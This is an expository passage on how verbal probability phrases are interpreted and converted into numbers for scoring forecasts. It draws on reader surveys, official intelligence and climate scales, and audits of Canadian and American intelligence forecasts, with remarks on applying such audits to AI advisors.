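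"Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" cause the same trouble. Each had a median of 40% in Kucharski's quiz, and the middle 80% of answers spanned 40 points or more. Sherman Kent's rule against giving "possible" an adjective also looks sensible, because "realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases. A scorer who converts "possible" to 40% credits the advisor with a forecast it may have been avoiding. There is a good case for not scoring the bare word and instead reporting how often the advisor used it.

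Readers also interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and colleagues in which people gave the same expressions higher numbers when the event was common. They seem to have combined the writer's word with their own idea of how often such events happen. This complicates an audit, because some of the accuracy of a reader's number can come from the reader's knowledge rather than the forecast. For example, a reader who knows that governments usually survive confidence votes might give "may well survive" a higher number for that reason.

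An event's severity affects how people interpret probability words, even when the events being compared are equally common. In a 2006 experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, also covered in that review, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia. A plausible explanation is that speakers soften bad news out of tact, and listeners who know this correct for it. Users might interpret the same sentence from an AI advisor either way, depending on whether they expect a machine to be tactful.

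In medicine, the official and ordinary meanings of a probability word can differ greatly. European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of lay people and found average readings of "rare" between 7% and 21%, at least 70 times the top of the official range.

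Subtracting the value of "likely" from 100% does not reliably give the value of "unlikely". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that positive expressions generally lie closer to 50% than their negatives do. Kucharski's quiz shows the same pattern, most clearly for "probable" at 75% and "improbable" at 10%. A table that assumed symmetry would put "improbable" at 25%, fifteen points above the median reader's answer.

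Negative wording can also change what people do. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose success was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities. Two advisors could therefore have identical calibration when a table is used to convert their phrases to numbers, and still lead their users to different decisions.

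### The official lists disagree

Governments and scientific bodies have tried to standardize what probability words mean. The American standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version gives a numerical range for each of seven grades. The current UK yardstick replaced an earlier list from Britain's Defence Intelligence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a third scale in its reports. The table compares the grades that have a rough counterpart in all three.

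| Phrase | US, ICD 203 | UK, older Defence Intelligence list | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost (or virtually) certain | 95–99% | over 90% | over 99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | over 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | over 66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | under 33% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Almost no chance, remote, exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | under 10% | under 1% |

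In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues found it startling that the US and UK, two close allies, disagreed on the meaning of every phrase. An American analyst who saw a 30% chance of a coup would call it "unlikely", while a British colleague using the UK's older list would call it a "realistic possibility", which then covered 25–50%. The UK has since narrowed that phrase to 40–50%, according to Kucharski. The median answer in the quiz was 60%, above the official range.

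The IPCC's ranges are also open-ended. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes 99%, although Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may suppose it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. If the range runs to certainty, the midpoint of "likely" is 83%, compared with 67.5% on the American list and 62.5% on the older British one. If 75% of the events an advisor called likely happen, the advisor is overconfident by the IPCC's midpoint and underconfident by the other two.

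ICD 203 treats "improbable" as a synonym for "unlikely", with a range of 20–45%. In Kucharski's quiz, the median answer for "improbable" was 10%, well below that range. Kent had worried that the word would sound too dismissive for a 30% chance, and the quiz suggests he was right.

### Whether readers follow a list

A list could still work if readers consulted it. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 volunteers from the general public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, two for each of "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", and gave the lowest, best and highest probability that the writer might have meant. One group saw only the words. The other groups could click through to the ICD 203 table, hover over the phrase to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it.

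Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the span the two cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges overlap by 10 points out of 19, so agreement is 53%.

Mandel and Irwin objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) that this formula gives people lower scores for being precise. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% is entirely within the official range of 55–80%, but scores only 60% because their range covers 15 of the official 25 percentage points. Mandel and Irwin instead measured the share of the reader's own range that falls inside the official one, so this reader scores 100%. They also dropped answers whose minimum exceeded the maximum, where the original analysis had swapped the two numbers.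 Scores rose in every group, and the ranking of the formats barely changed.

| What readers saw | Overlap, first measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate inside official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The last column, which comes from the original analysis, is the most useful for an audit because most conversion tables assign a single number to each word. Without help, readers put 41% of their best estimates outside the official range. Even that figure makes the list look better than it is, because the ranges are so wide that a reader who takes "likely" to mean 56% and one who takes it to mean 79% both count as agreeing with it. "Unlikely" did worst on both measures of overlap. Best estimates for the two negative phrases had a standard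 deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for the positive ones.

Fewer than half the people given a link to the table clicked it, and those who did consulted the table for about two of the eight sentences. An AI developer that publishes a glossary somewhere on its website should expect users to consult it no more often. Putting the numerical range in brackets after the word worked much better, but Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader who sees "likely [55–80%]" may take the range as the analyst's margin of error for that event, when it only defines the word.

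Ho and colleagues tried changing the list to suit its readers. They drew up probability ranges from how Canadian intelligence analysts understood the words, then tested them on British analysts. The best version matched 79% of the British analysts' interpretations, against 53% for the American list and 56% for the British one. For most phrases, the British analysts' interpretations were closer to the American list than to the British one. The samples were small (34 Canadians and 27 Britons), but a similar exercise with hundreds of members of the public also improved on the IPCC's scale. The share of interpretations matched rose from about 26% to between 41% and 50%, even though the participants had the IPCC's definitions available.

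### Why "moderate confidence" is not a probability

Intelligence reports also use "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. A probability describes the chance that a statement is true, while a confidence level describes how good a basis the analyst has for judging that chance. Friedman, Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with a fair coin, which most people would say, with high confidence, has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst could also have moderate confidence that a coup has a 5% chance of succeeding. A conversion table can't correctly assign a probability to "moderate confidence", because the phrase is compatible with any probability.

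In practice, analysts blur probability and confidence. The American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, published in January 2017, included a chart of probability words, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the judgment that Vladimir Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Most readers would conclude that the National Security Agency thought the judgment less probable, and perhaps it did, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

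Ordinary speech doesn't strictly separate confidence from probability. If an AI advisor writes "I'm fairly confident the bill will pass", it is natural to read this as a statement about the bill's chances. But if it writes "The bill will probably pass (moderate confidence)", the word "probably" expresses the probability, and a scorer should ignore the remark in brackets when converting the forecast to a number.

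### Ways to build a conversion table

The simplest way to turn probability words into numbers is to take the midpoint of each range on an official list. Anyone can check the list, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the outcomes. This method suits analysts whose employer requires them to use the list, but it suits an AI advisor only if the developer has trained or instructed it to do the same. Even then, most users will read the words differently from the list. Using midpoints also assumes that forecasts are spread evenly across each range. A writer who says "unlikely" mainly for chances near 20% will look miscalibrated under ICD 203, where the midpoint for that word is 32.5%.

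Using the median reader's interpretation replaces the committee's opinion with the audience's. This suits an audit concerned with what users would take from the advice, and a few careless answers have little effect on the median. But readers differ from survey to survey. In *Perception of Probability Words*, another online survey, the middle half of readers put "likely" between 65% and 75%, so Kucharski's median of 75% is at the top of that range. Quiz takers also see phrases on their own, without an event that could influence how they interpret them. And although a phrase like "realistic possibility" has a median of 60%, many people understood it differently.

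An auditor could instead ask the forecaster what probabilities their words stand for. Only this method can distinguish a forecaster who misjudges events from one who uses words unusually. It works best if the forecaster records the numbers along with the words, because someone who supplies the numbers afterwards can choose ones that make their record look better. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that recorded both for eight years, writing phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" in its reports. A language model's words and numbers may also disagree, which needs separate testing.

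The speaker's numbers also don't show what the audience understood. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. An auditor using a table based on the Chiefs' own number would have scored them as sceptics.

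A fourth method, which Wang and colleagues used, gives each word a whole distribution. Psychologists often use a membership function, which records how well each number fits a word, from 0 for "not at all" to 1 for "absolutely". Ho and colleagues asked their Canadian analysts to rate how well each phrase fit every tenth percentage point from 0 to 100. Ranges built from these ratings gave the 79% match with British analysts, while ranges built only from each person's best-fitting number gave a 58% match. The extra detail evidently improved the match, but it required eleven ratings per phrase instead of one. A membership function is not a probability distribution, so a scorer has to rescale it or use the spread of readers' best estimates instead.

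A distribution also lets the scorer measure the penalty for ambiguity, because disagreement among readers adds the variance of their readings to their average Brier score. In Kucharski's data, the standard deviation is 10.3 points for "likely", which adds about 0.011 to the score, and 20.5 points for "realistic possibility", which adds about 0.042. But using a distribution makes it harder to state a single calibration verdict.

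When an advisor never agreed to an official list of what probability words mean, the number the median reader assigns to each word seems the most defensible starting point for an outside auditor, who should also report the spread of readers' answers. Repeating the audit with the midpoints of an official list is a useful check on how much the verdict depends on the numbers assigned to the words.

### What is lost when everyone agrees on the words

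Even if every writer and reader used the same table, words would be coarser than numbers. A forecaster who can tell 60% from 75% has to call both "likely" under ICD 203. Friedman and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy in data from the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world affairs, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

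Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range it fell in, as though the forecaster had used the right word and the reader had converted it perfectly. For example, a forecast of 72% became 67.5%, which worsened its Brier score from 0.078 to 0.106 if the event happened and improved it from 0.518 to 0.456 if it didn't. Over many forecasts, rounding worsens the average score only if the lost detail contained real information. To avoid counting related forecasts as independent, the researchers averaged the scores within each question and then compared the questions.

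They tried the seven ICD 203 ranges, seven equal ranges, three ranges to imitate confidence levels, and two to imitate phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely true than false. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became with each set of ranges.

| Forecasters | Score with numbers | ICD 203 | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
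| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses from rounding look large partly because their scores were so close to zero. A 98% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The median loss was much smaller, at 1.7% with the ICD 203 ranges and 142% with only two ranges. The ICD 203 ranges do better than seven equal ranges because they are narrow at the ends of the scale, where good forecasters make many of their predictions.

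For ordinary forecasters, fine detail near 0% and 100% was less useful. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the whole group's most extreme forecasts to the outer two of seven equal ranges, the median score improved slightly, as one would expect if some people say 99% when they should say 93%. Superforecasters lost accuracy from rounding everywhere on the scale, and on average they could make meaningful use of about eleven ranges. Working in a team, practicing a lot and having one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning were associated with a greater ability to use fine distinctions. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once Friedman and colleagues accounted for forecasting skill.

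The forecasters all gave numbers, so the experiment cannot show whether people think differently when they have to answer in words. It does suggest a minimum for the accuracy lost by using words. For the whole group of forecasters, rounding to the ICD 203 categories worsens the score of 0.153 by 0.7%, or roughly 0.001. Disagreement among readers over "likely" worsens it by about ten times as much, by the calculation from Kucharski's data. An AI advisor of ordinary skill would therefore lose very little accuracy by using seven well-understood words, and the main loss comes from users understanding the words differently. For an advisor as good as the superforecasters, having only seven categories starts to matter, and an audit based on its prose will make it look less accurate than it is.

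## Audits of Canadian intelligence forecasts

If forecasters use a fixed table to convert probability words into numbers, auditors don't have to argue over which table to apply. Following Sherman Kent, Alan Barnes gave his analysts such a table while he directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic intelligence for Canada's Privy Council Office and senior officials across the government. In his table, "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. The numbers appeared beside the words in internal versions of the division's reports but not in the finished ones.

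The psychologist David Mandel wrote in a 2014 Policy Options article that Barnes was already tracking how forecasts turned out when the two met. Mandel offered to do the statistics, and the quality control became a research project. Their first paper covers reports from March 2005 to December 2011.

### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514 scores

Fifteen analysts wrote the reports, which usually contained several judgments per page. Mandel and Barnes counted a judgment only once if a report repeated it, and scored 39% of the total.

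| Stage | Left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 | |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | Explanations of events, and forecasts with an "if" |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 | Wording such as "could" or "might" |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | Mixed or insufficient evidence about what happened |
| Scored forecasts | 1,514 | 30 forecasts by teams, 18 with missing data |

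About 580 judgments were conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes dropped them all, though they could in principle have scored any whose condition later came true. The loss of another 381 forecasts, which had no clear outcome, is more troubling. Specialists wrote the forecasts for decision-makers and generally tried to be specific, yet one in five was too vague to judge. An AI advisor that mentions the future in passing will probably be too vague more often.

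Two subject experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. They judged separate sets, except for 50 forecasts that both judged, on which they agreed 90% of the time. Some forecasts had no deadline. One, for example, was that distrust between a country and a group would almost certainly stop them from forming a stronger alliance. In such cases, Mandel and Barnes inferred a deadline from the period the report covered.

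### Accurate but underconfident

The average Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the base rate would have scored 0.240, and the split into variance, discrimination and calibration error shows where the improvement came from:

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

Dividing 0.182 by 0.240 gives 76%, the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts explained. Discrimination can also be measured by how often the analysts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not. They did so 94% of the time, counting ties as half. By coincidence, 94% is also the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. The paper counts a 50% forecast as a prediction that the event would not happen, and Mandel's article leaves such forecasts out, but there were too few to change this share much.

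The calibration error of 0.016 amounts to a typical gap of about 13 points. That gap is too large to be due to chance, because perfectly calibrated analysts making 1,514 independent forecasts on the same nine-point scale would have had an average error below 0.001.

The analysts' average probability was within one percentage point of the base rate, so they did not expect too much or too little to happen overall. But they were underconfident. Their probabilities implied that they would be on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, and they were on the right side 94% of the time. Mandel and Barnes put the underconfidence at 7.6 percentage points, with a 99% confidence interval from 7.0 to 8.2. This interval treats the forecasts as independent, which is optimistic because fifteen people made them about one part of the world, in a period that ended with the Arab uprisings of 2011. But even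 if the forecasts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the interval would widen to roughly 6.5 to 8.7.

Mistakes in judging outcomes don't explain the result either, because they tend to make forecasters look overconfident. The scale may explain part of it, because it had no point between 90% and 100%. Someone who thought an event was 97% likely had to record either 90% or 100%, and a few hundred sensible choices of 90% would look like underconfidence.

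The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, with a median of 10.6 points against 4.4 on easier ones. This is surprising because people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. The underconfidence was also greater on questions that mattered more to policy (7.1 points against 4.4). Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts grow cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences, since they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. But they were not just playing safe, because they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

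Another possible explanation is that the experts, who rated the difficulty of the questions afterwards, rated a question as harder partly because the analyst had been cautious about it. In any case, difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

### Putting the vague forecasts back

An auditor who drops every vague forecast may be dropping the worst ones. Mandel and Barnes tested for this by restoring the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes. They coded the outcome as 0.75 if the event had partly happened, 0.25 if it had mostly not happened and 0.5 if the outcome was unknown. The Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090.

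This test is more lenient than it looks. A 90% forecast with an unknown outcome scores $(0.9-0.5)^2=0.16$. If the forecast had been clear enough to judge, it would have scored 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.41 if both outcomes were equally likely. In general, entering a fraction $m$ instead of a yes or no lowers the expected score by $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 for unknown outcomes and about 0.19 for partial ones. Adding these amounts back for the 381 forecasts raises the overall score to between 0.13 and 0.14.

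For the second test, Mandel and Barnes restored the forecasts that used words like "could" and "might", and gave each a probability of 50%. The score rose to 0.097. Every 50% forecast scores 0.25, so the result depends mostly on how many forecasts were restored. Restoring all 372 with clear outcomes would have given about 0.109, so the test apparently omitted some or gave them partial outcomes.

Restoring both excluded groups on the stricter terms gives a score of 0.15 or 0.16, about twice the published figure but still much better than 0.25. The analysts therefore still show skill when both groups are included, although the published score overstates it. Neither test measures whether "could" and "might" were well calibrated, because the researchers, not the analysts, chose the 50%.

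### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

Since the analysts were consistently too timid, Mandel and Barnes tried making their probabilities more extreme with a formula:

$$t=\frac{f^a}{f^a+(1-f)^a}$$

Here $f$ is the original probability, $t$ is the corrected one and $a$ sets the strength of the correction. When $a$ is 1, nothing changes, and values above 1 push probabilities away from 50%. In terms of odds, the formula raises the original odds to the power $a$. With $a$ at 2.2, for example, a probability of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes about 92% (11 to 1).

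Mandel and Barnes tried every value of $a$ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and 2.2 gave the lowest calibration error, 0.0018. At that value, the typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. But some of the adjusted probabilities, such as 92%, were not on the division's scale, so they also tried rounding each one to the nearest point on the scale.

| Analyst's probability | After the formula | Nearest point on the scale |
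|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

This simpler version does almost as well, with the calibration error of 0.0021 mentioned earlier. However, it turns 90% into certainty and 10% into impossibility, a drawback that barely affects the calibration error. One of the division's forecasts called it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. The correction would change that forecast to 0%. If 2% of such events happened, the squared error for the group would be only 0.0004, but an official who took the forecast literally would not prepare for a war.

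The correction also improves overall accuracy less than the drop in calibration error might suggest. The formula leaves discrimination unchanged, so the Brier score falls only from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement. Because they adjusted only one number and had 1,514 forecasts, this probably exaggerates the gain only slightly for those years, but it doesn't show whether the correction would have worked on the next year's reports.

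They warn against fitting such a rule to a small set of forecasts, and advise other organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without studying their own records. An overconfident office that copied the 2.2 would make its errors worse. If readers have already learned to allow for an office's underconfidence, and the office starts correcting its forecasts without telling them, they will correct a second time and end up overconfident. The developer of an AI advisor could cause the same problem by releasing a version that hedges less.

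### Whether the questions were easy

The Canadian forecasts were far better than those in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, where the best forecasters explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes. In their commentary *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) question whether the two sets of results are comparable. Tetlock's experts forecast anonymously, often five or more years ahead. The Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 59% of which covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. Tetlock and Mellers add that the best teams in their own forecasting tournament achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods.

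Tetlock and Mellers also suspect that many of the questions were easy. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which requires a probability of 90% or 100% for an event that happened, or 0% or 10% for one that did not. The experts who rated difficulty classed 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers ask what they were harder than. A weather forecaster in Phoenix can get an excellent Brier score without being any better than a colleague in St. Louis, where the weather is more changeable.

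The variance of 0.240 does not answer this objection. It is close to the maximum of 0.25, so the events were split fairly evenly between those that happened and those that did not, unlike rain in Phoenix, but the variance depends on how analysts phrase their forecasts. A year of peace counts as a yes for "the ceasefire will hold" and a no for "the ceasefire will collapse", though both forecasts are about the same question. The Canadian set included both kinds of statement. An analyst who always expected the status quo to continue, and phrased half of the forecasts each way, could face a variance of 0.25 and appear to explain most of it. A better test would compare the analysts with somebody who always bets on the status quo.

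In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts to test whether easy questions could explain the earlier results. This time they translated terms such as "likely" into numbers, which they could do for 2,013 of the forecasts. These again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

The most confident forecasts, those of 5% or less or 95% or more, were as well calibrated as the rest but discriminated less well. This suggests that easy topics don't explain the forecasts' accuracy. Analysts are presumably surest about easy questions, so if easy topics were the explanation, the most confident forecasts should have discriminated best. The key judgments, which analysts place at the front of a report, were also as accurate as the other judgments.

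Neither result establishes that the questions were difficult. The analysts are known to be underconfident, and some of their 75% forecasts were about events that were nearly certain, so their confidence is a poor guide to difficulty. Key judgments are chosen for their importance, and an important question can be easy. Giving the same questions to outside forecasters at the same time and comparing the scores would be more convincing. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that the analysts were accurate on the questions they chose to address, but not that other people would have found those questions difficult.

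The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were too imprecise to translate into probabilities. When Mandel and Barnes set them all to 50%, the full set still did much better than several guessing strategies, according to *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. If the 2,013 translatable forecasts had averaged 0.074, as in the first study, the average for the full set would be about 0.15. That score is respectable, but readers could not have used nearly half the forecasts as odds.

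### One office and its former director

Barnes had left the secretariat by the time the first study appeared (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*), but he was still assessing a division that he had run, with standards he had introduced. He had limited influence on the scores because the experts who judged the outcomes had no connection with the division. He had more influence on the comparisons between groups, because he sorted the analysts into junior and senior, sometimes departing from the usual threshold of four years' experience, and reviewed the ratings of difficulty and importance. The finding that senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909, with 0.94 overall) therefore depends partly on his opinion of who counted as senior.

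Mandel and Barnes released the probability, outcome and ratings for each of the 1,514 forecasts, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The released data do not include the forecasts' wording, so outsiders cannot check whether a forecast really came true or was as hard as the experts thought.

The scores also reflect the work of the office more than that of individual analysts. An analyst drafted each forecast, usually after consulting other experts and officials, and a manager then reviewed it. Managers also had the final say on whether a statement was an unconditional forecast, which it had to be to enter the study. The review may have made the forecasts more accurate, more cautious, or both. This hardly matters to users, who receive only the reviewed version. An audit of an AI advisor similarly evaluates a whole system, because the advisor's answers depend on the developer's instructions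 and search tools as well as the underlying model.

How far the results apply to other offices is less clear. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014) reports similar accuracy and underconfidence for 1,422 forecasts, some of them from interdepartmental committees, but the same researchers did that study within the same government. Few intelligence organisations keep track of their forecasts, and a division whose director insists on a word list and checks the outcomes is probably better than most. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that neither this research nor their own shows that analysts are typically well calibrated. In his article, Mandel is also sceptical of people who try to explain the good results away.

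An average score also does not show what the mistakes were about. Roughly 90 of the 1,514 forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts whose only mistake was missing the start of a world war could expect little praise.

### What readers made of the words

All these scores use the office's own numbers, which readers of its finished reports never saw. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, review about ten years of the Canadian research and reanalyse its data. They confirm that the forecasts were accurate and underconfident, whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers to them. But they also find that the forecasts lose accuracy if readers rely on their own interpretations of the probability words, a loss the abstract calls "substantial" without giving a figure.

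Readers' interpretations may do no harm, because the office's numbers were too close to 50%. In Kucharski's quiz, the median reader took "almost certain" to mean 95%, while the office recorded it as 90%. The recalibration formula suggests that such events happened about 99% of the time, so the median reader would have been closer to the actual rate than the office was.

Readers who take a forecast as weaker than the office intended lose more accuracy than this reader gains. If an event has a 99% chance, reading the forecast as 95% instead of 90% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0065, while reading it as 75% worsens the score by almost 0.05. A few such readers can therefore outweigh many who read the forecast as slightly stronger than intended.

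Mandel and Irwin recommend that intelligence organisations include numerical probabilities in their reports. Barnes's division already wrote down such probabilities but removed them from its reports, so it would only have needed to leave them in.

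## Audits in which outside readers supply the probabilities

Few forecasters privately record numerical probabilities as the Canadian division did, so an auditor usually has to get them from readers. Lehner and colleagues tried this on fourteen documents about Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism. Nine were annual forecasts from Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis, and three came from Jane's, a publisher that covers the world's armed forces. The other two were the declassified key judgments of American National Intelligence Estimates from 2006 and 2007. The wording was often vague. For example, Stratfor's 2006 forecast for Iran gave one ayatollah "a fair chance" of election to a clerical assembly.

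In these audits, researchers list the events that a document forecasts, several readers infer a probability for each one from the text, and other people judge whether each event happened. The researchers then score the inferred probabilities as if the document had included them.

### From a document to a score

*Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011) explains how to list the events a document forecasts. Each event statement keeps the document's wording, even if vague, but drops probability words and adds a time span if the document has none. For example, the estimate on terrorism described new jihadist networks as "increasingly likely to emerge", which became "There will be new jihadist networks" between April 2006 and April 2007. Policy recommendations and purely hypothetical events do not count as forecasts.

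The treatment of conditional forecasts is less satisfactory. According to the 2012 paper, the list left out forecasts that depended on other events, but the written rules allow some of them. The terrorism estimate said that threats to American interests would become more diverse if jihadism continued to spread. Because the estimate also predicted that it would continue to spread, under the rules this becomes an unconditional forecast that threats will become more diverse. A reader then has to judge the probability that jihadism will keep spreading and that threats will become more diverse, which the estimate never gave.

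Six employees of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, served as readers. Five had worked in intelligence or policy and one in law. Three read all fourteen documents, and the other three read only the two intelligence estimates. Each reader saw the whole document and the list of events, and wrote down the probability the author seemed to have in mind for each event. Readers could skip events, but a majority gave a number for every event except one. The researchers averaged the answers.

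The people who judged the outcomes saw only the list of events. Under the *Group 1 Instructions for Establishing Ground Truth*, they knew that the authors had expected some of the events and not others, but not which ones. If one judge said yes or no and the other could not tell, the researchers accepted the answer. If two judges contradicted each other, the event was void unless a third broke the tie. These are four of the events from the estimate on Iraq:

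| Event, January 2007 to mid-2009 | Readers | Average | Judges | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | Yes, don't know | 0.12 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Syria gives safe haven to exiled Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
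| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | Yes, no | Void |

The estimate described Turkey as "determined" to eliminate the safe haven. This conveys an intention without giving the chance of success, so it is not surprising that the readers disagreed.

Of the 237 events, 115 happened, 72 did not and 50 (21%) were void, close to the one in five that Mandel and Barnes lost in their Canadian study. Many of the events came in pairs from a single sentence, so there are fewer independent tests than events.

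The readers agreed fairly well. For the 201 events that all three regular readers answered, the intraclass correlation was 0.70. This statistic is 1 if readers always give the same number, and 0.70 means that about 30% of the variation in single readings came from the readers rather than the events. Averaging three readers' answers raises the reliability to about 0.88 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Agreement was lower, at 0.62, among the six readers of the two intelligence estimates.

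### Why the same forecasts looked both good and bad

The average absolute error, the distance between the imputed probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.356, whereas a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5. Readers gave an average of 74% to events that happened and 52% to those that did not, so discrimination was also poor. Yet the forecasts were, on average, only 11 points from perfect calibration.

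| Imputed probability | Events | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 8% |
| 20% | 7 | 57% |
| 30% | 4 | 25% |
| 40% | 15 | 47% |
| 50% | 13 | 23% |
| 60% | 15 | 47% |
| 70% | 29 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 85% |
| 90% | 51 | 80% |
| 100% | 6 | 83% |

In a sample this small, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have shown an average gap of about seven points, so the observed gap of 11 points is respectable. The largest group of forecasts, at 90%, looks overconfident by ten points. Reading errors as large as the readers' disagreement implies would explain about three of those points, and the researchers' correction for misjudged outcomes removes about four more.

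Lehner and colleagues attribute the poor error score to what authors choose to write about. Short documents for busy officials leave out the obvious, so few forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Authors also prefer to describe what they expect to happen instead of what they don't. As a result, 114 of the 187 probabilities were between 70% and 90%.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of $p$ has an expected absolute error of $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.42 at 70% and 0.18 at 90%. With the mix of probabilities in the table, the average error under perfect calibration would be about 0.32, not much lower than the actual 0.356.

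Absolute error is a bad score for forecasts because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect an error of 0.42 by saying so, but only 0.30 by saying it is certain to happen. The Brier score encourages honest forecasts. The researchers used absolute error because it is easy to understand, and they don't claim that it encourages honesty.

Phrasing affects discrimination here as it did in the Canadian audit. Suppose an author gives twenty events an 80% chance and sixteen of them happen. All the forecasts are in one group, so discrimination is zero. If the author had instead given half of the events a 20% chance of not happening, discrimination would have been 0.09. The Brier score would have been 0.16 either way.

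### Whether selection distorts calibration too

Lehner and colleagues could think of no reason why these habits should make calibration look better than it is. They are right if authors choose which forecasts to publish only by how probable they think the events are. If 80% of all the events an author privately rates at 80% happen, leaving out the events rated at 99% doesn't change that 80% figure.

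Selecting forecasts by difficulty affects how well calibrated an author looks. Suppose an author rates 200 events at 80%. Half are on familiar subjects, where 95 out of 100 happen, and half are on puzzling ones, where 65 out of 100 happen. The author is perfectly calibrated overall but would look overconfident by 15 points after publishing only the puzzling half. Lehner and colleagues expected a similar effect, and thought calibration would look slightly better with the easy forecasts included.

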